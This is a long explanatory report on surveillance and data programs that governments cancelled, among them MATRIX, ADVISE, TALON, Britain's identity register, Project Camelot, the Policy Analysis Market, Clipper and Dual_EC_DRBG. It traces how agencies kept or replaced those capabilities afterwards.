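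States soon began to leave MATRIX. Some objected to the cost or the effect on privacy, and some doubted that they could legally send state-owned records to Seisint's computers. When five states remained, the organizers changed the system's format to address these concerns, but Michigan then left too. According to the National Research Council, claims that such systems could protect privacy by revealing identities selectively continued with MATRIX, but no research program supported them.

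MATRIX's federal grant ran out on April 15, 2005, with Connecticut, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania still taking part. No law ended the program. An official who helped coordinate it said that states would either take over the search application or it would "no longer exist," according to The Vindicator's *MATRIX Grant for terrorism database expires*. People disputed whether privacy objections had ended the federal government's interest.

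The shared database closed, but all four states went on using the software that searched it, according to the news story *Police Still Using Matrix-Type Database*. Florida and Ohio signed one-year agreements with LexisNexis, which by then owned Seisint. ASIS International's *Feds Exit the Matrix* (2005) says the two states planned to use state funds, but American City & County's *Police Data Sharing Is A Work In Progress* says they were using federal grants. If the second account is right, federal money still supported the technology after the federal program ended.

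Florida wanted to go further, and within weeks of the closing its law enforcement department asked contractors to propose a successor that could search insurance, financial, property and business records. Officials hoped to share the data with other states again one day.

The closing therefore did more to cut the link between the states than to end their ability to search. The government had never owned Seisint's commercial records, so they remained after the grant ended. Separate state contracts also replaced the single federal pilot, which made the new arrangement harder for outsiders to follow because they had to ask each state what its police were searching.

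### Homeland Security dropped ADVISE for commercial software

The Department of Homeland Security's research directorate created ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement) in 2003 to search many databases for suspicious patterns among people and organizations. It was one of 12 major data-mining programs at the department, according to Washington Technology's *Data mining program near rock bottom* (2007).

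GAO (2007) found in February that the department had added security controls to ADVISE but had not assessed the risks to privacy. GAO recommended a privacy impact assessment, a step that DARPA had also skipped for Total Information Awareness. The department replied that such an assessment was not well suited to the tool and instead produced a guide for the people who build and run systems. However, the department had already used ADVISE on real people's records. Its reply might have been reasonable if the software were still being tested on invented data.

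In the summer of 2007, the DHS inspector general and the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007) both found that three ADVISE pilots had used personally identifiable information between 2004 and 2007 without the required assessments. The privacy office said this had "created unnecessary privacy risks," Deseret News reported. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*, the inspector general found that the pilots were "operational" and not just technical trials, and that the department had quietly halted them in March.

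News accounts describe the three pilots differently. The Monitor lists one on biological threats, one on weapons of mass destruction and a classified one on emerging threats. Deseret News lists weapons of mass effect, immigration enforcement and the department's intelligence analysis office. The lists may partly overlap, since the intelligence office could have run the classified pilot, but nothing in the Monitor's list obviously matches immigration enforcement.

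The department scrapped ADVISE later in 2007. GAO links the decision to the privacy reviews, but ADVISE also had few supporters inside the department. The inspector general had warned that the program was close to cancellation and needed more support to survive. An office that depended on the software might have argued for fixing the paperwork and restarting the pilots.

ADVISE had cost $42 million, and the department said it would use commercial software instead, according to EFF's *Analysis Dissemination Visualization Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)*. The department still meant to do this kind of analysis after its own tool ended, so the case is a replacement, at least in intention. The switch also made the work harder to trace. EFF could file a freedom-of-information request about ADVISE in 2007 because the program had a name and its own budget, but a commercial product that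 several offices buy separately may appear only as a software license.

### TALON's reports went to the FBI

After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon created the Threat and Local Observation Notice system, or TALON, to collect reports of possible threats to its people and facilities. The Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA), a Pentagon office that worked against foreign spies and terrorists, kept the database.

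In 2005 the public learned that TALON contained reports on antiwar protesters, some of whom the military had already ruled out as threats. The Pentagon reviewed the database that December and deleted "a large amount of information," according to Route Fifty's *DOD pulls plug on Talon database* (2007). The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (June 2007) found that the program was lawful but that the Pentagon had kept some raw information longer than its own directive allowed, according to Aftergood's summary, *TALON Database Complied with Law, IG Says* (2007). Officials had stored reports without deciding whether they needed them for law enforcement or for protecting bases.

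Two months later, the Pentagon announced that it would close TALON on September 17, 2007. A spokesman, Army Colonel Gary Keck, said that the database's analytical value had declined and denied that public criticism was the reason, according to CBS News. But criticism may have contributed to the decline, because it had led the Pentagon to delete many reports and may have made personnel more reluctant to file new ones.

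The Pentagon kept a copy of the remaining TALON data to comply with intelligence oversight rules, according to JURIST's *DOD ending TALON military database of domestic terror threats in September* (2007). Keeping the records left the people in them exposed to future use of the data, but it also preserved evidence for investigators of what the military had collected. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon's Counterspies*, a collection of declassified documents, includes examples of TALON data on protests.

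New threat reports went to Guardian, a classified FBI system. The Pentagon called this an interim arrangement and said it might build a replacement or use existing systems, but gave no timetable. Reporting continued without a break, though now under the FBI's rules and legal powers. In August 2008 the Pentagon also closed CIFA and moved its counterintelligence work to a new center at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A senior Pentagon counterintelligence official said at the time that collecting scattered reports was still a good idea, but that the reports did not belong in a counterintelligence database.

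The transfer resolved one objection because the military no longer ran its own database of reports on civilians. But the reports were no easier to inspect, since Guardian's contents were secret. A protester who suspected that a base had filed a report now had to deal with the FBI as well as the Pentagon.

### Britain destroyed its identity register

Opponents of Britain's National Identity Register also feared that the state would gather too much information in one place, although the register was a database of people and did not search for suspicious patterns. The Identity Cards Act 2006 created it to hold cardholders' fingerprints and biographical details. One of the government's aims was to help employers check whether job applicants could legally work in the country, according to *Managing digital identity* (2026), a study by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

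The coalition government that took office in May 2010 made abolishing the program one of its first projects, saying it wanted "to reverse the erosion of civil liberties." The Home Office, the interior ministry, estimated that this would save about £86 million over four years, after closure costs, and said it had stopped another £835 million of planned investment up to 2019.

The Identity Documents Act became law on December 21, 2010. According to the Home Office's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny of the Identity Documents Act 2010* (2018), it repealed the 2006 act, canceled existing cards, banned the government from issuing more, and gave ministers two months to destroy all the information in the register. The National Audit Office dates the cancellation to 2011, which matches when the cards became invalid, on January 22, rather than when the law passed.

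The government had issued fewer than 15,000 cards, and the register held the cardholders' details on about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes. Workers magnetically wiped and shredded the disks and tapes, and the Home Office planned to burn the remains to generate energy, according to its *ID card database destroyed*. In March 2011 the minister responsible, Damian Green, told Parliament in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* that contractors had certified the destruction. He placed the certificates in the parliamentary library, with a note on the method. Decommissioning the systems and destroying the data cost £375,000, and ending or changing the suppliers' contracts cost £2.253 million.

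This evidence comes from the government and its contractors, but it is much more specific than the usual announcement that a program is over. It includes the number of disks and tapes, the method and cost of destroying them, and the contractors' written confirmation that the destruction met the act's requirements.

The law did not remove everything connected with the cards. Parliament's human rights committee wanted the duty to destroy data to extend beyond the register, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights Committee report on Identity Documents Bill* (2010). As passed, the section on destruction covers only information recorded in the register. Separate identity cards for nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area also continued, according to a UK Parliament bill summary.

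The act even widened one power, letting passport officials require ministers, government departments and certain credit reference agencies to supply information for checking an application. Officials must delete that information after deciding on the passport, unless the government considers it useful for preventing or detecting crime. The Home Office was still using the power routinely in fraud investigations when it reviewed the act in 2018.

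### Digital identity returned without the register

British governments kept looking for a way to confirm people's identities online. GOV.UK Verify, part of a program that began in 2010, relied entirely on approved companies to check identities. In 2018, a government review body recommended closing it, and it shut in 2023 with almost 10 million accounts. By then the government was building its own service, GOV.UK One Login, which more than 13 million people had used by January 2026.

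The National Audit Office found that the aims of British identity policy had stayed broadly the same, from tackling illegal work to making public services easier to use. But One Login does not recreate the register. A person can use the same login for many services, but each department must still find that person in its own records, which may list them under a different name or reference number.

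Prime Minister Keir Starmer tried to revive state-issued identity in September 2025 with a digital ID that people would need to prove their right to work. The government backed away from making it compulsory in January 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UK government backtracks on plans for mandatory digital ID* reported, and in March it consulted the public on a free, voluntary version. A cross-party committee of lawmakers called the plan a "fiasco," according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, canceled it in July 2026.

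Burnham, a junior minister responsible for identity cards in the 2000s, had warned days after Starmer's announcement that the new plan could also take up time and achieve nothing. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, blame the failure on a secretive and rushed process. The plan was not in the governing party's manifesto, and the government had not set aside money for it.

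It was not immediately clear what Burnham had canceled. The government had spent about £15 million developing the policy, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026), but the digital ID was not yet in use. When asked which part was ending, the prime minister's spokesperson mentioned the consultation and the departments' preparations. One Login would continue, along with a government app and a digital wallet, which stores official documents on a phone. The wallet's first document, a card for military veterans, was already in use in January 2026, and officials were testing a digital driving license, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the government's first digital wallet a reality* (2026).

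Employers would still have to check that workers could legally take a job, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Private companies already do many of these checks. In September 2026, the National Audit Office described the UK as having no plan for a government-issued digital ID but many of the parts that could support one. Responsibility for the policy had moved from the Cabinet Office to the culture and digital ministry, so the officials who would write any new proposal were still in government.

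### Why some endings lasted longer

The five cases differ in whether officials destroyed the data, whether a law stood in the way of continuing, and whether anyone still needed the work done.

| System | Data | Legal barrier | Remaining need |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPPS II | Not known; much of the software survived | Ten conditions before launch | TSA had to screen every passenger |
| MATRIX | Vendor kept its databases | None | Police still wanted to search records |
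| ADVISE | Not known | None | Little support for the tool, but analysis continued |
| TALON | Many reports deleted, copy of the rest kept | None | Bases still reported threats |
| National Identity Register | Destroyed | Law abolished the cards and register | Employers and agencies still checked identities |

Destroying the register made the British decision hard to reverse, because any successor would have had to enroll people and collect their fingerprints again. But the program was still small. Deleting 15,000 people's details inconvenienced few of them, while deleting the accounts of One Login's 13 million users would disrupt many public services. A legislature has a better chance of ending a system completely if it acts before the system is in everyday use.

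Repealing the 2006 act also removed the legal basis for a national card. When Starmer's government tried again, it began preparing a new bill, which gave lawmakers and the public months to object before any technical work started. The Pentagon could send its threat reports to the FBI, and Florida could sign a contract with LexisNexis, without new legislation. But the British repeal law prohibited only particular cards and a particular database, so later governments could pursue the same aims with other technology.

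A government may drop a system even when it still needs the work that system was meant to do. TSA still had to screen passengers, so a replacement for CAPPS II was almost certain, but the original plan's pattern searches and risk ratings were dropped. ADVISE had little support within its own department, and its privacy failures gave officials a reason to end it. GOV.UK Verify also closed, despite its millions of accounts, after government reviewers concluded in 2018 that the project could not succeed.

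## Does a backlash push research into secrecy?

The National Research Council blamed Congress for driving the Pentagon's data-mining research out of public view. Two other canceled programs suggest that a backlash can have that effect but doesn't have to. After the Pentagon canceled Project Camelot, an Army study of revolutions, in 1965, the Army split the research into smaller studies and the Pentagon classified more of it. In 2003, the Pentagon canceled the Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA-funded plan for trading forecasts of instability in the Middle East. Within eight years, intelligence agencies had taken up the idea twice, in a secret market for their own staff and in a tournament open to volunteers.

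### Project Camelot's plan and exposure

The Special Operations Research Office (SORO), founded in 1956 (Sztankai, 2024, *Project Camelot*), studied foreign societies for the Army. American University in Washington, D.C., ran it under contract. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reconstructs SORO's most ambitious project, Camelot, from the office's papers and government archives. Camelot's planners wanted a model that could predict when a society would turn violent and show how the Army might help prevent it. They planned to list the likely causes of revolution, check the list against 21 conflicts since 1940, study five countries in depth, and then test the model on a single country. The work was to take three to four years and cost $4 million to $6 million, which would have made Camelot the largest social science project in the postwar United States.

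Camelot was unclassified, which made it easy to expose. In the spring of 1965, the anthropologist Hugo Nutini visited Chile to see whether SORO could do research there, and told Chilean scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying for the project. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, then teaching in Chile, had recently turned down an invitation to join Camelot. He had a document naming the Army as its sponsor, and he showed Chilean scholars that Nutini had lied. Newspapers on the left and right denounced a "Pentagon plot," and a committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation. The United States had sent troops to the Dominican Republic that April, as Rohde points out in a later essay for the Stimson Center, giving Latin Americans a fresh reason to distrust an Army study of their politics.

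Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled Camelot on July 8, 1965, hours before a congressional inquiry was to begin. Researchers had not started collecting data, and Chile was not among the five countries they had proposed to study. Rohde attributes the cancellation mainly to a turf war. The State Department resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy, and one of its officials almost certainly leaked the story to the American press.

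### What the Army did next

The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment on the causes of "Communist inspired insurgency." It told the staff to divide the research into separate studies and to stress the limited aim of each. The Army also wanted two kinds of description, one to show military officials why a study mattered to them and another that universities and foreign governments would accept.

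In August, the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, sent the military services a confidential directive to classify documents that mentioned American involvement in another country's internal defense or revolutions. Researchers could disclose individual studies but not how these served the larger purpose. Brown also suggested gathering data abroad through subcontractors, or even through the subcontractors' own subcontractors. These internal papers are stronger evidence than most accounts of hidden research because they show officials ordering the secrecy and explaining why.

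The new system of outside review added to the secrecy. President Lyndon Johnson had told the State Department to check government-sponsored foreign research. The department's review council, which did not review grants to universities, rejected only six of the 284 studies it examined in its first two years. But in its first year it attached extra conditions to 40 percent of studies, typically a higher level of classification or closer coordination with American embassies. The council judged whether a study would embarrass the United States, and a secret study was less likely to do so.

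SORO survived, but the Army barred its staff from discussing their work in public or contacting foreign scientists without permission. Up to 50 people faced layoffs, and several senior researchers left. SORO became the Center for Research in Social Systems in 1966, according to Rohde, or in 1965, according to the American University Library. The library also holds records of student protests in 1968 and 1969 against classified research at the university. American University gave up the center in 1969, and the American Institutes for Research, a private nonprofit, took it over.

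### Did protest move the research to contractors?

Rohde argues that the rift between universities and military researchers widened in the late 1960s and eventually produced a group of for-profit research companies that paid little attention to academic social science. *Armed with Expertise*, Cullinane's (2013) review of Rohde's book, describes the same sequence, in which universities distanced themselves from military money, Congress cut spending, and new research organizations grew out of the old ones. On this account, the protesters drove the research off campus, where students and faculty could no longer question it.

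Camelot's cancellation made the research more secret, but the larger backlash against the Vietnam War ended much of it. The Pentagon had $27 million for research on foreign areas in fiscal 1968. In the later essay, Rohde reports that the Pentagon's budget for social research on foreign affairs fell to $3.3 million in 1969 and almost to zero in the following years. If the two figures cover the same kind of work, funding fell by nearly nine-tenths in a year. Some of the research may have continued under other headings or in classified budgets, but contractors could not have taken over all of the old program with so little money.

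*Project Camelot and the 1960s Epistemological Revolution* (Solovey, 2001) focuses more on the affair's effect on social science itself. In Rohde's summary, Camelot's public collapse led scholars to doubt that they could separate science from politics or produce value-free knowledge. Rohde disagrees, noting that many American scholars defended the project. At a joint meeting of professional associations in December 1965, an audience member who suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems "was demolished by the panel," according to SORO's newsletter. Scholars were angrier at the State Department, whose reviews they considered censorship.

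Rohde's evidence makes a sudden change of attitude in 1965 unlikely, though the newsletter had an obvious reason to describe the panel as friendly. Much of the evidence also comes from the first year or two after the cancellation, and doubts about objectivity could have spread more slowly. Professional associations did begin to debate their members' ties to the government. In 1966 most anthropologists endorsed a committee's advice to avoid secret intelligence work, though their association never made its ethical code binding.

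Some of SORO's work has since returned to public view. A project called Assessing Revolutionary and Insurgent Strategies has republished original SORO studies and issued updated editions for American special operations forces.

### Minerva brought open research back, until 2025

In 2008 the Pentagon resumed large-scale funding of social science at universities through the Minerva Research Initiative. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the military had made too many mistakes because it did not understand the countries it was dealing with. Minerva's research was unclassified, and its administrators promised to respect academic freedom. Rohde credits them with addressing the ethics of individual projects but argues that openness could not answer the broader objection that military money makes scholars study the world as a set of threats to the United States.

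Minerva nearly ended in 2020, when President Donald Trump's budget proposed dropping its main funding and stopping 23 projects early, according to Redden (2020). WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reported that critics said the program had fallen somewhat short of its promise, although a National Academies review that year found the research was high quality. Minerva survived until March 2025, when the Pentagon ended all its social science funding. That stopped 91 studies on subjects such as extremism, disinformation and climate change, according to a Science report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*.

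The Pentagon said it wanted to save money and focus on technologies essential to defense, according to its press release in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap." Evans (2025), in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*, puts the saving at $30 million and argues that the closure may have violated Congress's authorization for the projects. Evans lost three Pentagon-funded projects and so is not a neutral source. Unlike the Army in 1965, the Pentagon did not say the canceled research still had valid aims, and officials who consider a subject worthless have little reason to keep studying it in secret.

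### How the Policy Analysis Market would have worked

The Policy Analysis Market began as a test of prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose value depends on future events. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives an insider's history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. He helped design the market for Net Exchange, one of two small firms that DARPA hired in 2001. The program later passed to Poindexter's Information Awareness Office. Net Exchange planned to cover eight Middle Eastern countries, with contracts on matters such as economic growth, political stability and American military activity.

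Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the project's website. One contract pays $1 if Jordan's monarchy falls, and another pays $1 if Iraq's government survives a month of war. Traders can also buy contracts on each combination of outcomes:

| | Iraq's government survives a month | Iraq's government falls sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
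| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

A price of 35 cents implies a 35 percent chance that the monarchy will fall. A trader who thinks the real chance is 50 percent can expect to gain 15 cents on average by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The prices of the combinations also imply that Jordan's monarchy has a 60 percent chance of falling if Iraq's government survives the month (0.30 divided by 0.50), but a 10 percent chance if Iraq's government falls sooner (0.05 divided by 0.50). Hanson wanted to ask similar questions about American policy, such as how withdrawing troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The prices would show which events traders expected to occur together, though not necessarily whether one would cause the other.

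With so many combinations, a trader might wait a long time for someone to take the other side of a bet. An early trial failed because a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. The designers then tried an automated market maker, software that always offers a price and adjusts it after each trade. In laboratory tests, it let six people set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker would lose money on average, so the project set aside $50,000 to subsidize it and planned to keep bets small.

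### The one-day cancellation and Hanson's defense

On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the Policy Analysis Market as a plan to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled it the next morning. Headlines collected in Hanson's *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* include "Betting on terror" and "Pentagon battiness." Critics called the market ghoulish and a waste of money. They also feared that terrorists might buy contracts on an attack and then carry it out.

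Looney considered that last danger very unlikely, because the bets would be too small to yield much profit. Terrorists could already make far more by betting against airline shares. It was harder to say whether the prices would be accurate. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out the company that had made the faulty part. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, they drove down the shares of that company's successor the most, although investigators were focusing on foam insulation from another supplier. A small market in Middle Eastern politics would have had far fewer traders to correct such mistakes.

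Hanson replied that the senators' accusation was false, because the market would not have taken bets on individual attacks. Nobody in Congress had asked the designers whether the accusation was true or whether they could remove the most offensive parts. But the project's website had invited the misunderstanding with a sample screen in the background that showed contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

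The defense is persuasive for Hanson's market, but less so for FutureMAP, the wider program. DARPA had used a biological attack on Israel as an example when describing FutureMAP to Congress. Forrest Nelson, an economist on the other firm's team, said, "We wanted to set up a market on terrorist attacks," according to Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004). His team wanted to limit trading to a few people from the security agencies, which Nelson thought would have avoided the public relations problem.

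In *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, Hanson later analyzed several hundred articles about the affair and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favorable. This suggests some of the hostility came from misunderstanding. But Hanson was judging coverage of a project he had helped design, and articles that quoted its designers would include more of their defense.

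### The idea returned twice

In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on a classified network, much as Nelson had proposed. Employees with security clearances forecast world events for points instead of money. The market ran until 2020 without any public outcry.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, took a more open approach with a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited volunteers and submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country would leave the euro. IARPA scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event happened, an 80 percent forecast earned an error of 0.04 and a 20 percent forecast earned 0.64. Hanson's university entered a team that used a prediction market with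 combined bets, so part of the canceled design was tested in public.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, IARPA asked teams to beat the combined forecast of a control group by 20 percent in the first year. The project beat the control group's forecast by 60 percent that year and 78 percent the next, and IARPA then dropped the other teams. Short training in probability and working in teams both improved volunteers' accuracy. The project also put its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, which were even more accurate.

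Its researchers also compared a market with asking people for probabilities. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues found that the market beat a plain average of the volunteers' answers. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for excessive caution, teams' answers beat the market without any betting.

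### Why the two programs diverged

The Army wanted to help friendly governments defeat insurgents, and secrecy protected its studies from other countries that might object. IARPA wanted to know which forecasting methods worked, and it could learn that from a public contest without revealing how the intelligence agencies would use them. But an intelligence agency's sponsorship does not make research open. A forerunner of IARPA took over the Total Information Awareness prototype under a code name.

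IARPA could also ask about wars and coups in its tournament, as the 2003 market would have done, without the feature that had caused the most offense, which was letting people make money by betting on them. The Army could not fix Camelot in the same way, because Chileans objected to the project's sponsor and purpose. It could only give up the research or make its own involvement harder to see.

Camelot's planners had intended to publish each country study, but that did not protect the project. SORO depended on Army money, so the Army could silence the staff as soon as trouble began. The tournament's researchers worked at universities and published their results in academic journals, and thousands of volunteers had seen the questions. Outsiders know much less about the agencies' own market. Tetlock and Gardner's book repeats a newspaper report that the project's best forecasters were about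 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, but the analysts' forecasts were classified, so readers could not check the comparison.

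## What happens when the agency still wants the capability?

Opposition can stop a program even though the agency still wants the capability. The agency may then look for a replacement, as the Army did when it split Project Camelot into smaller studies. It may also change its methods, its contractors or the legal power it uses. After the public rejected a plan to give the government spare keys to encrypted phone calls, the NSA relied on secret methods of weakening encryption. The Pentagon found other contractors when Google's employees objected to a project for analyzing drone video. The NSA ended a program that collected email records under one legal power, but it could still get similar records under others. It gave up a related phone records program, however, which had cost a lot and produced very little.

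### The Clipper chip offered the government a spare key

In the early 1990s, phone makers were preparing to sell devices that encrypted calls so well that police could not listen in. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary program to protect callers' privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement. The NSA had developed the encryption, and a military contractor would build it into a chip called Clipper, according to EFF (1993).

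The plan relied on key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with someone else for safekeeping. Every Clipper chip had a permanent 80-bit key. The government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at a Treasury Department office, and neither half was any use alone. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new temporary key. Before the conversation started, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key, and use it to decrypt the temporary key and then the call.

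EFF objected that the administration had settled on this answer before any public discussion. Others called the plan an attack on civil liberties or disliked that it worked only in hardware, according to a description of *Privacy on the Line* on the book website Skoob. An official comment period drew hundreds of objections and two letters of support. The Commerce Secretary approved the standard anyway in February 1994, which allowed federal agencies to buy the chips (White House, 1994). President Bill Clinton had already directed the attorney general to buy devices with money from a Justice Department asset-forfeiture fund (White House, 1993).

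The standard did not attract customers after it was approved. Because it was voluntary, buyers could choose other products, including free encryption software, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way to encrypt calls with the chips without giving the police a usable key. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check the block of data that was supposed to carry the key. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on the equipment Blaze tested. EFF blames both public opposition and Blaze's discovery for the plan's failure, and says the plan was dead by 1996.

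The government had overridden almost unanimous objections during the comment period, so critics had more influence through what they chose to buy than through their comments. The administration also kept pursuing its aim. When it approved the standard, it promised to develop other key-escrow products with industry, and it used limits on the export of strong encryption to encourage companies to adopt them. It largely lifted those limits in 2000.

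### The NSA also weakened encryption in secret

In September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a program to make commercial encryption easier to break, partly by influencing technical standards. According to the Times, after the agency lost the public fight over Clipper, it pursued the same goal in secret.

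That account gets the order of events right but may exaggerate how much Clipper's defeat changed. American intelligence had used such methods long before 1993. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and sold weakened machines to foreign governments for decades, as the Washington Post reported in 2020. Secret weaknesses also could not fully replace Clipper, which would have let police decrypt calls with legal authorization, because a hidden weakness helps only those who know about it. The FBI kept asking publicly for access to encrypted messages.

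The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST included in a 2006 standard. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA supplied the generator, according to *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, a presentation by a NIST cryptographer (Kelsey, 2014).

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The software holds a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* to produce its output and multiplies P by *s* to produce its next secret number. Someone who sees the output should not be able to work back to *s*. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* first and set P equal to *d* times Q. That person could then multiply the output point, *s*Q, by *d* to get *s*P, which reveals the next secret number and everything the generator produces afterward.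 The software removes 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this danger publicly in 2007. They did not know whether anyone had *d*, and nobody has published it since. The case that the NSA planted the weakness therefore rests on the design, the agency's failure to explain the two points, and the leaked documents. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

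In early 2006, two independent studies had already shown that the generator failed a well-established security test, as the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Publishing the design had allowed outside experts to check it, but NIST issued the standard that June without acting on what they found.

### NIST withdrew the generator and changed its rules

NIST, which later came to host the US center for testing AI models, has little power to make private companies follow its standards, so it depends on their trust. Within weeks of the 2013 reports, NIST advised the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment, according to a timetable in Kelsey (2015). It removed the generator from the draft standard in April 2014.

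Dark Reading reported that the concerns also led NIST to review how it develops all its cryptographic standards. NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory committee to investigate, and the committee recruited a panel of experts. Each expert wrote a separate report. NIST (2014) published all the reports with the committee's conclusions, so outsiders could see where individual experts went further than the committee.

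The reviewers found that NIST had ignored warnings about the generator because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). They advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with universities and industry. Kelsey, who worked on the standard, agreed that NIST had many reasons to reject or change the generator. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee did not tell it to stop. It said of the NSA's advice that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted," as quoted in Laurie's *VCAT report on NIST's process review* (2014).

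According to NIST, it sought public comments on its new procedures in February 2014 and January 2015 and completed them in March 2016. The procedures make openness and transparency formal principles and describe how NIST works with the NSA. They address the failure of 2006 more directly than a change of name or leadership would have. But NIST can reject bad advice only if it employs people who can recognize it, which depends on its yearly appropriation as well as its rules.

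### Unexplained numbers kept suspicion alive

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG also made people more suspicious of other work the NSA had given NIST. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which software uses to confirm who sent a message. The NSA had produced the curves from starting numbers called seeds but did not say where the seeds came from. Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers had reason to suspect a hidden weakness, given what the NSA did to Dual_EC_DRBG.

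NIST's method offered some protection. It scrambled each seed with a standard procedure and used the result to set part of the curve's equation, so nobody could start from a weak curve and work back to a suitable seed. But the NSA could have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to break. Bernstein and another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, described a method in 2017 that would have needed about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds to choose from.

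The most popular explanation was that the seeds came from a joke. Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, recalled that the source was a sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise," according to *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic. Solinas no longer remembered the exact words, and he died in early 2023. That year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for finding the original sentences.

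In October 2026, Anthropic's team showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock, not from sentences. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed this with independently written software. P-256, the most widely used of the curves, came from a run that began on August 16, 1997.

The discovery leaves far less room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about one billion options, or 2<sup>30</sup>. Bernstein and Lange's method needed roughly a trillion times as many. The NSA did skip about half of the valid seeds the procedure produced, including the first one in the run that led to P-256. Valsorda suspects a software bug or a side effect of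 the checking process, but has not found an explanation that fits. The estimate of one billion options already allows generously for skipped seeds.

Anthropic and Valsorda both say that specialists had mostly trusted the curves. In Valsorda's view, the suspicion still did damage by reducing confidence in sound encryption. The NSA could have prevented most of that damage by publishing a few lines about the clock and the generator in 2000. Because it said nothing, an apparently innocent choice looked much like a malicious one for 26 years.

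### Project Maven found other suppliers

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the video from drones. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and other objects in the images. Google was one of the contractors, but most of its employees learned this only in 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

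The protest succeeded at Google, but Maven continued because the Pentagon still controlled the money, the drone video and the project itself. The Pentagon already had other contractors, and Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data, took on a growing share of the work. By 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Maven among several offices, though an official complained that Congress was holding up the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In 2023 the agency that analyzes satellite images took over the image-recognition work.

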